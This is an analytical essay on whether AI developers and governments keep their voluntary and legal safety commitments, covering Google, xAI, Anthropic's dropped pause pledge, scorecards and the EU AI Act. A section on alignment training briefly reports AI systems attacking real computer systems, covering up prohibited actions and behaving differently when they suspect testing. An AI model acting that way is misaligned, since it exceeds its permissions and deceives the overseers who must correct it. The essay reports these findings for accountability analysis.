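Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on industry benchmarks, but did not publish a safety report with the model. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. In mid-April, Google published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and tests. According to TIME, Google took more than a month to publish detailed information on its safety tests.

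In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025). The letter appeared on the website of PauseAI (2025), an activist group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI. The lawmakers argued that Google had promised to be publicly transparent about its tests and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, took part.

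In April, Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a model card once the model was generally available. After the letter, a spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. Google also told reporters that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the March release.

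Google has a defence on timing, because the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing the results of each model's risk assessment. The 2023 White House commitments, a separate promise to the US government, came closer to a deadline because companies promised a report on every significant new public release, but they set no date either. Calling the release experimental is a weaker defence, because anyone could use the model and the risks of misuse don't depend on the label.

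Google has less of an excuse for not saying whether governments were involved. Companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outside bodies were involved, so they should say so even when none were. Google's April model card did not address this, and Google did not answer when reporters first asked. Giving the British institute access only after release is harder to call a breach, since companies committed to outside evaluation only "as appropriate".

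Inability is very unlikely to explain Google's delay. Google had more money and staff than almost any other developer, and it said the tests were done. A month earlier, Anthropic, a much smaller company, had published a long report on the day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of how developers document tests for chemical and biological misuse, counts Google's eventual report among the three most detailed of that spring. Writing it may well have taken several weeks, but Google chose the release date and could have waited until the report was ready.

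Like Google, OpenAI released a product before its safety report, launching its "deep research" tool in February 2025 and publishing the report about three weeks later. This suggests that companies under competitive pressure treated safety reports as something that could wait. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a report under its safety framework and said that the British institute had received early access. So the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was most likely late because Google was unwilling to hold back the launch, though there was some ambiguity about when the report was due. The harm was probably modest, unless the delay hid something that outside testers would have caught.

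### xAI's draft

On the day of the deadline, xAI published a framework marked as a draft. It applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. The company missed that date in May without public comment. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, with no safety report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results at the time. It published the final framework and a model card for Grok 4 in late August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

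xAI could say that the Seoul text lets approaches evolve and does not forbid drafts. That might excuse an early version with gaps. It is much less convincing for a draft that excluded every model the company was offering or building, and it does not explain why xAI missed a date it had chosen itself.

Writing a framework would also have cost xAI little. The company had raised $6 billion in December 2024 and ran one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Cohere, Naver and Magic, all with far less computing power, had published frameworks by the deadline. xAI was less than two years old and may have had few people who could write one, but it had nine months and enough money to hire them. Unwillingness is therefore a better explanation than inability.

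xAI's conduct elsewhere also suggests that it can disclose information quickly when it sees a reason to. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how the model answers, after two embarrassing incidents in early 2025 involving unauthorised changes to them. OpenAI and Google do not publish theirs.

Assessors disagree about xAI's final framework. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, while the Future of Life Institute argues that the framework has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The disagreement may come from the framework's wording, which describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI did not answer the institute's survey and may have safety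 staff it has not disclosed.

### The companies that published nothing

A basic framework is perhaps ten or twenty pages long. METR offers example drafts, including one for companies whose models are behind the frontier, and invites companies to ask for help. Lack of expertise is therefore a poor excuse for having no framework, though it could explain a bad one. The six companies that METR listed in December 2025 as not having published a framework are in very different positions.

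Inflection AI and 01.AI have the best excuse, because neither was likely to build a model that posed new severe risks. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. In early 2025, 01.AI gave up training the largest models. But both companies accepted the commitments after these changes had happened or begun, and each could have published a page explaining that it had no frontier model and what it would do if that changed. They seem to have neglected a duty that no longer mattered much to them, and the consequences for safety are probably small.

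Mistral is harder to excuse because it still builds large models and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. It has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which providers of the most capable models agree to write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission. Mistral might therefore have an unpublished framework, but that would not satisfy a promise to publish one.

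The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last in its index in July 2026. Mistral, which releases open models that users can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but got no response to its survey.

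Mistral's objection is a reason to discount part of its grade, but it does not explain why the company has not published a framework. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have downloaded the weights. But the developer of an open model can still test it before release and decide in advance which results would make release too dangerous. Meta published such a framework while it was releasing open models, and the Seoul text contains no exception for them. The institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down severe risks. If they sincerely think a framework is pointless, the failure to publish one is still unwillingness, because Mistral agreed to do so.

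Zhipu and MiniMax build competitive models, and each raised hundreds of millions of dollars when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Zhipu does not seem secretive. It answered the institute's survey, and its chief executive was the only one from the nine graded companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe.

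Zhipu seems to leave severe risks to the Chinese government, an approach that the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". Chinese companies also have a domestic alternative to the Seoul process. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed safety commitments with similar language on testing and transparency. A Chinese developer might reasonably give priority to its own government's rules. It might also worry about publishing views on catastrophic risk before officials have settled theirs, although no public evidence confirms this. Chinese law evidently does not prohibit publishing such views, since the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks in July 2025. Low priority seems a likelier explanation than inability for Zhipu's failure,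 but this guess is less certain than the one for Mistral. MiniMax has disclosed too little to support any further conclusion.

The Abu Dhabi government backs TII, which makes the Falcon models, so lack of money is an unlikely obstacle. Local law is also an unlikely obstacle, because G42, an AI company in the same city, published a framework on time. TII has given no public reason that would support another explanation.

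### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most careful study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. It scored sixteen companies on an older set of eight domestic, non-binding commitments, made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, from Stanford, Brown and Harvard, favour more public disclosure by AI companies.

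Researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

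Money alone can't explain this ranking. Apple was among the richest companies in the world, and Anthropic had a small fraction of Apple's staff. Apple signed in July 2024, about a year after the first group, so part of its low score may reflect having had less time to comply. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical safety guidance, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The guidance may have helped members comply, or companies that cared more about safety may have been more likely to join.

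Unclear promises raised some scores and lowered others. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had no models that produce either. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps, because the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

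Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights against theft, averaging 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. A zero does not establish that a company had no protection or broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues gave one whenever they found too little public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and they had not promised to publish this information. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models at all.

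The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute is more current and less tied to particular promises. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. For the index, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator.

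| Company | Overall grade (score) | Answered the survey | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes | Published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | Yes | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No | Never promised |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | Published |
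| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | Never promised |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | Not published |

These grades do not measure compliance. Alibaba and DeepSeek got poor grades without breaking any Seoul commitment, because they never accepted one. Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments. Another gives companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement, which the institute organised, and a third gives them credit for answering the institute's survey.

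The index is more useful on how promises have changed. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. A company can openly weaken its framework without necessarily breaching the Seoul commitments, but dropping the promise to stop in the extreme case would breach them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe (Future of Life Institute). The rewritten pledges give companies more room to do that, but they don't show that any company intends to.

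Revisions also make it harder to tell which promise a company should be held to. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. An assessor has to compare a company's conduct with the version in force at the time, and separately ask whether the company changed the rules because they were about to become inconvenient.

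### Why silence and negligence look alike

An assessor who relies on public documents will give the same score to two companies that publish nothing, even if one tests its models thoroughly and the other does no tests. A company that publishes an impressive procedure and ignores it may score better than either. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, its statement that Anthropic and Meta have "substantially implemented" their frameworks is based on what companies reported about themselves.

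In the table, the five companies that answered the survey all rank above the four that did not. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer. The answers also gave reviewers more evidence to reward, so some of the gap may come from the survey itself.

A low score on a promise about testing, security or staffing may mean only that outsiders don't know what the company did. This is hardly a problem for promises to publish something, because a company that doesn't publish has broken its promise. Mistral, for example, promised a public framework and hasn't published one.

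Letting outsiders see confidential material solves part of the problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI systems escaping control inside the companies that build them. METR said it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in its earlier evaluations. A company that expected the evaluators to find serious neglect would have had more to lose by agreeing. Because the four companies took part voluntarily, their cooperation is better evidence about them than about other companies.

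### What companies do once they know of a problem

A company may fail to fix a danger because it hasn't noticed it. Once an outside evaluator reports the danger, the company no longer has that excuse, so its response should reveal more about its willingness to act. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for such responses. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 211 of these findings described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and that 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

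The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company documented publicly and credited to the outside finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and binding government action in just one case.

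The study does not establish that the other 154 problems went unfixed. If they had, that would be strong evidence of unwillingness. A company may repair a flaw without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers or admitting fault, or include the fix in its next model without crediting whoever found the problem. Some weaknesses, such as vulnerability to prompts that get around a model's safeguards, have no complete remedy yet. A company may also disagree that a finding is serious. The 86 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on how often companies failed to act, and the true share could be much lower.

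Leaving a finding unanswered does not usually break a Seoul commitment. But acknowledging a report takes little effort, and a company can say that it has dealt with a problem without explaining how to exploit it. The low rate of public responses suggests that most companies feel little need to answer to outside evaluators. To find out whether they act on the findings, someone would have to repeat the original tests on later versions of the same models. If a company had known about a problem for months and an affordable fix was available, but the problem persisted, inability would be an unlikely explanation.

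## Which safety promises can no company yet keep, or not keep alone?

Any of the twenty Seoul companies could have written a safety framework, so those that didn't have little excuse. Other safety promises are harder to judge. Some require technology that nobody has, so companies are unable to keep them. Companies could keep others, but some refuse to make the necessary sacrifices, and some say they would make them if their rivals did. Strictly speaking, both groups are unwilling, since they could act today. But a rule that bound every company might be enough to get those waiting for their rivals to comply, whereas those that don't want to make the sacrifices at all would see it only as a burden.

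### Knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Companies' checks on whether a model has reached one of their risk thresholds are becoming less reliable as models improve.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, and that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

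One difficulty is a shortage of hard tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in a test set, testers can't tell how much more it could do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that time horizon estimates came to depend more on the analyst's choices as models could complete more of the older tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, and those for earlier models by less. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the estimate for one 2026 model ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

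The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the scores of individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's method and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. But if METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were off by as much as people differ from one another, a model's horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 20 hours could really be 9 or 46. The trend is good enough for forecasting, but a company deciding whether a particular model is below a threshold needs the individual score.

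A time horizon doesn't itself measure danger, and a model with a high one can still have weaknesses. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may also suspect they are being tested and behave differently than in real use.

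Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are hard to apply for similar reasons. METR investigated this at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check this, because the published report leaves out some key findings. Even with all the evidence, two honest assessors could disagree about whether a threshold within so wide a range had been crossed.

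### Protecting model weights from states

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professional hackers, level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 the standard operations of leading state hackers. Level 5 should stop even the most capable states' top-priority operations. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

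Companies have claimed much less than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should withstand most attackers who don't work for a state, but excluded sophisticated state attacks. xAI's framework of August 2025 made a similar claim about non-state attackers. Both claims correspond to roughly RAND level 3 at most. Google's framework recommends RAND levels up to 4 for models with certain abilities, but outsiders can't tell from a recommendation what security Google has achieved.

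Anthropic has since strengthened its defences. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. The number is evidence of effort, but an outsider can't tell from it which attackers could still get in.

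### Showing that alignment training will hold

Companies also rely on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. A company that counts on this training as a safeguard should have evidence that the model still behaves as intended in situations its training did not cover.

Testing can provide only part of that evidence. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 tests, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The estimate also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which may not be true in new situations.

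Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Such behaviour is also getting harder to monitor, because the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

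Researchers have made some progress. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a quite different test fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits. So some training carries over to new situations, but a developer can't tell from a good score alone whether it has. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describing most current models as pretty well aligned.

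### Stopping is always possible

It is unfair to blame a company for not using a test or defence that doesn't exist. But the Seoul commitments don't require companies to build models they can't make safe. A company may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. A company that can't tell hasn't met this condition, and it can stop without any new technology.

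Companies could object that this reading would have stopped all of them years ago, since nobody can rule out a severe risk with certainty. The objection has some force, because the text asks for an assessment without specifying how confident the company must be. An honest best estimate may therefore be enough. But a company can't claim the risk is impossible to estimate and also use an estimate to justify going ahead.

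The same failure can therefore have more than one cause. A company may be unable to measure a risk and also unwilling to stop until it can, and the commitment's text is ambiguous about how much uncertainty the company may accept. Losing customers or investors is a reason not to stop, but it doesn't make stopping impossible. If the company continues, it breaks a public promise, but it breaks the law only if a statute such as the EU's AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53 imposes a matching duty.

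### Safeguards that companies could pay for

Many safeguards need no scientific advance. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems to check whether it follows its safety measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). By early December, OpenAI had announced that it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

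Both companies could have done this earlier. Evaluators may leak trade secrets or find something embarrassing. Those are real risks, but a company that keeps evaluators out because of them is choosing to do so. Much security work below RAND's level 5 is also a matter of choice. A company can give fewer people access to the weights and keep the weights on fewer machines if it accepts that its researchers will work more slowly.

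Extra spending doesn't guarantee a solution to alignment. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. That is good evidence that the company is willing to try, but it may still be unable to show that its models will behave as trained in new situations.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic could always have kept its best-known safety promise, which it made in 2023 in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise covered both development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, and did not depend on what other companies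 did.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in second place would not have to stop under such a rule. If every company had the same rule and thought that a rival was ahead, none would stop.

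An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* gives both reasons). Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected, and pointed to RAND's doubts about security level 5. These last two are fair reasons to rewrite a promise about measurement or security, but they don't explain why the company couldn't pause.

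Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic did explain the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments require, but the promise in those commitments to halt in the extreme case has no exception for a company whose rivals keep going. The text concerns the risk from the company's own model, so on the more natural reading the new policy conflicts with it. Anthropic could argue that a risk is tolerable if competitors would impose it on the world anyway, but that stretches the text. The commitments are voluntary, though, and Anthropic would have to cross a threshold before the conflict affected what it did.

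Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause less than two months after California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. The law might have made that promise enforceable, but no public evidence suggests that this was why Anthropic removed it.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories at the start, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 six days later. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as people who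 want AI to advance faster.

Anthropic did drop its promise to pause alone, as critics say. They also cite its share prospectus, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did too. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the prospectus told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next and that this may give the company an advantage. A company willing to slow down with its rivals might write the same thing, because the advantage is real for as long as the race continues.

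### How a firm can want restraint and still race

A simple example with invented numbers makes the company's argument more precise. Two firms each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or race ahead. The numbers include both a firm's profits and its share of the danger, and higher numbers are better for the firm.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
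| **Firm A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both firms do best, with 3 each, if both hold back. But if firm A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. B reasons the same way, so both can end up racing and getting 1 each.

What A does depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is p, A can expect 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so holding back is better only if p is greater than one half. This condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If A has five rivals, each has an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, and one racer is enough to spoil the result, the chance that all five hold back is only about 33 percent. That is below one half, so A would race even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

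Now suppose a firm gets 4 instead of 2 by racing while its rival holds back, perhaps because it would capture the whole market. Both firms still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each now does better by racing, whatever the other does. Such a firm might promise to stop if its rivals stopped, and would then gain by breaking the promise. Holding back becomes the better choice if racing carries a penalty greater than 1, which is the one-round version of the earlier argument about punishment. With the table's original numbers, A only needs to be confident that B will hold back, which depends on whether anyone can check that it does.

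The model leaves out how one firm's choice affects later choices. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Restraint by one company might slow that cycle even if no other company stopped.

Firms can also slow down a little, which the table doesn't allow for. Anthropic has now done so alone, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Mathur reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted this. The company may extend the delay after a review in January, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). Leading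 American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. Competition therefore doesn't rule out slowing down alone, though it probably limits how long a company is willing to do so.

### Support for binding rules as a test

A company loses nothing by saying that it would stop if everyone else did, as long as it expects that someone won't. A better test is whether it supports binding rules for all companies and accepts them once they apply to it. With either set of numbers above, a rule that made both firms hold back would raise each firm's result from 1 to 3, so a firm that opposed every such rule would probably rather race.

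The test has limits, because a company may oppose a badly drafted bill in good faith, or support one that mainly burdens smaller competitors. It may also endorse strict rules because it expects them to fail. Support for a specific bill with expensive duties is therefore better evidence than a general call for regulation.

In September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed the general idea of slower development within nine hours of Amodei calling for it, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded and said that the details needed work. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. His plan had three parts, and Anthropic committed on its own only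 to the first, the outside evaluators (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026)).

The Business Times noted that competition authorities might not allow the companies to arrange a slowdown among themselves. If they don't, only governments can give the companies the legal power to coordinate. Any company could still stop alone or ask for a law.

Amodei's November 2026 proposal would let regulators block the training and release of models that pose unacceptable risks. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for research on its successors. Mathur reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint the company says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

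Anthropic's record on bills is mixed. In 2024, it asked California's legislators to weaken Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers. After amendments, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the milder Senate Bill 53 before it became law. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges the company has tried to weaken bills in both California and New York. The 2024 request partly supports the allegation, though a company can seek changes to a bill and still want it to pass. Overall, this is moderate evidence that Anthropic would accept joint restraint, and somewhat weaker evidence that it would accept strict rules written by someone else.

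OpenAI opposed Senate Bill 1047 and argued that such rules should be federal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now says that governments should require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Reporting demands much less of a company than stopping, so this is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a limit. OpenAI has also published measurements of how well its models learn in early training, although these help competitors see where it stands (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Its chief scientist presented them as a step towards shared safety standards. Publishing the measurements is stronger evidence of willingness than a statement of support, because a company with no interest in joint limits would have less reason to do it.

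Google and Meta also opposed Senate Bill 1047, while Musk supported it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Refusing broke no law, and the Act applies to Meta either way. The objection may have been sincere, but of these five companies, Meta has given the least public evidence that it would hold back if its rivals had to.

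## Do governments fall short for lack of capacity or lack of will?

Only governments can make rules that bind every developer. They have also made safety promises of their own, most of them vague and voluntary. Where they have fallen short, it is usually because they did not pass a law they could have passed, and less often because they lacked money.

### What money would buy a testing institute

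In the Bletchley Declaration, governments put "developing relevant public sector capability" on their shared agenda. The promise is voluntary and so loosely worded that a government could hardly break it. About ten governments have since set up an AI safety or security institute, a body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. The EU gave similar work to the European Commission's AI Office.

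| Body | Funding | How it gets to see models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (2025) | Developers agree to it |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million from Congress (2024) | Developers agree to it |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Developers agree to it |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million to set it up (2025) | Developers agree to it |
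| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Since August 2026 it can demand access to models on the EU market |

The British institute is the best funded of the four national ones. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay. A bigger budget would help it hire and keep people, but would not give it the right to access a model. Google let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, and another £50 million in funding would probably not have changed that.

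Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. It won a large majority, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill to do so. By the test Tallberg applies to EU members, the delay reflected a preference rather than a lack of capacity, since ministers had the votes to act. They may have had decent reasons, such as keeping the companies' cooperation. The delay broke no international commitment, because the promise was to British voters.

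Lack of means explains even less in the United States, home to most frontier developers. Congress gave the American institute a budget about an eighth the size of the British institute's, although the American institute can draw on the government's national laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test major models before release, but no federal law required them to.

Australia joined both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations but did not announce an AI safety institute until November 2025, a year after Canada, a country of similar wealth. Australia could clearly have afforded one earlier, so the delay seems to have been a matter of priorities, though the delay broke no commitment.

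The EU's AI Office has the legal power that the others lack, but many of its staff of about 125 in 2025 were lawyers and policy specialists. More money for engineers would therefore probably help it more than the others.

### Late authorities in the European Union

EU member states have a binding duty that is much easier to assess. The AI Act gave each of the 27 until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce it. Most missed the deadline, in breach of EU law, and by March 2026 only eight had given the Commission a single point of contact. Some of the others had chosen an authority but not yet passed the law that would give it powers. Germany's cabinet, for example, did not approve a bill to put the telecoms regulator in charge until February 2026.

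Naming an authority takes few resources. Denmark passed its law before the deadline, while Germany, with a much larger administration, was late. Germany has a partial excuse, because its coalition collapsed in November 2024 and the election and coalition talks took months. But the AI Act had been law since the summer of 2024, and Germany's election does not explain why most of the 27 member states were late. In several countries, ministries and regulators had to settle who would get the new powers, which takes time but not much money. The most likely general explanation is that governments gave the task low priority.

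Staffing the authorities is a different problem, because a small member state may be unable to find people who understand both machine learning and product safety law. Money or shared experts would help in that case.

The delay matters less for frontier AI because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. National authorities mainly handle prohibited practices and "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit.

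### Were the standards really not ready?

The duties for those high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards were late. Critics, including a coalition of more than 100 civil society groups, accused it of yielding to industry.

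In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the Act means by, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and it may guess wrong.

Late standards made compliance harder and more expensive, but companies could still have complied because the standards are optional. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and the Commission did not do so in time.

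The timing gives the critics some support. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out, but four months later the Commission proposed one. By then it was clearer how late the standards would be, so the letter may not have caused the reversal.

The content of the amendment is better evidence. The Commission first proposed that the duties start soon after the standards were ready, and no later than a set date, as one would expect if late standards were the only problem. The governments and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates, which make planning easier but mean the duties will wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished a year earlier. The Commission's proposal also relaxed duties that had little to do with standards, such as training staff to understand AI.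 Late standards therefore justify some delay but don't explain the whole package, and pressure from industry probably explains part of the rest.

None of this is a breach, because the EU's lawmakers changed their own law by the proper procedure and a company can't violate a duty that does not yet apply. The lawmakers also left in place the duties on providers of the most capable models. The episode is mostly evidence of how firmly the EU will hold to a deadline that industry dislikes.

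### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

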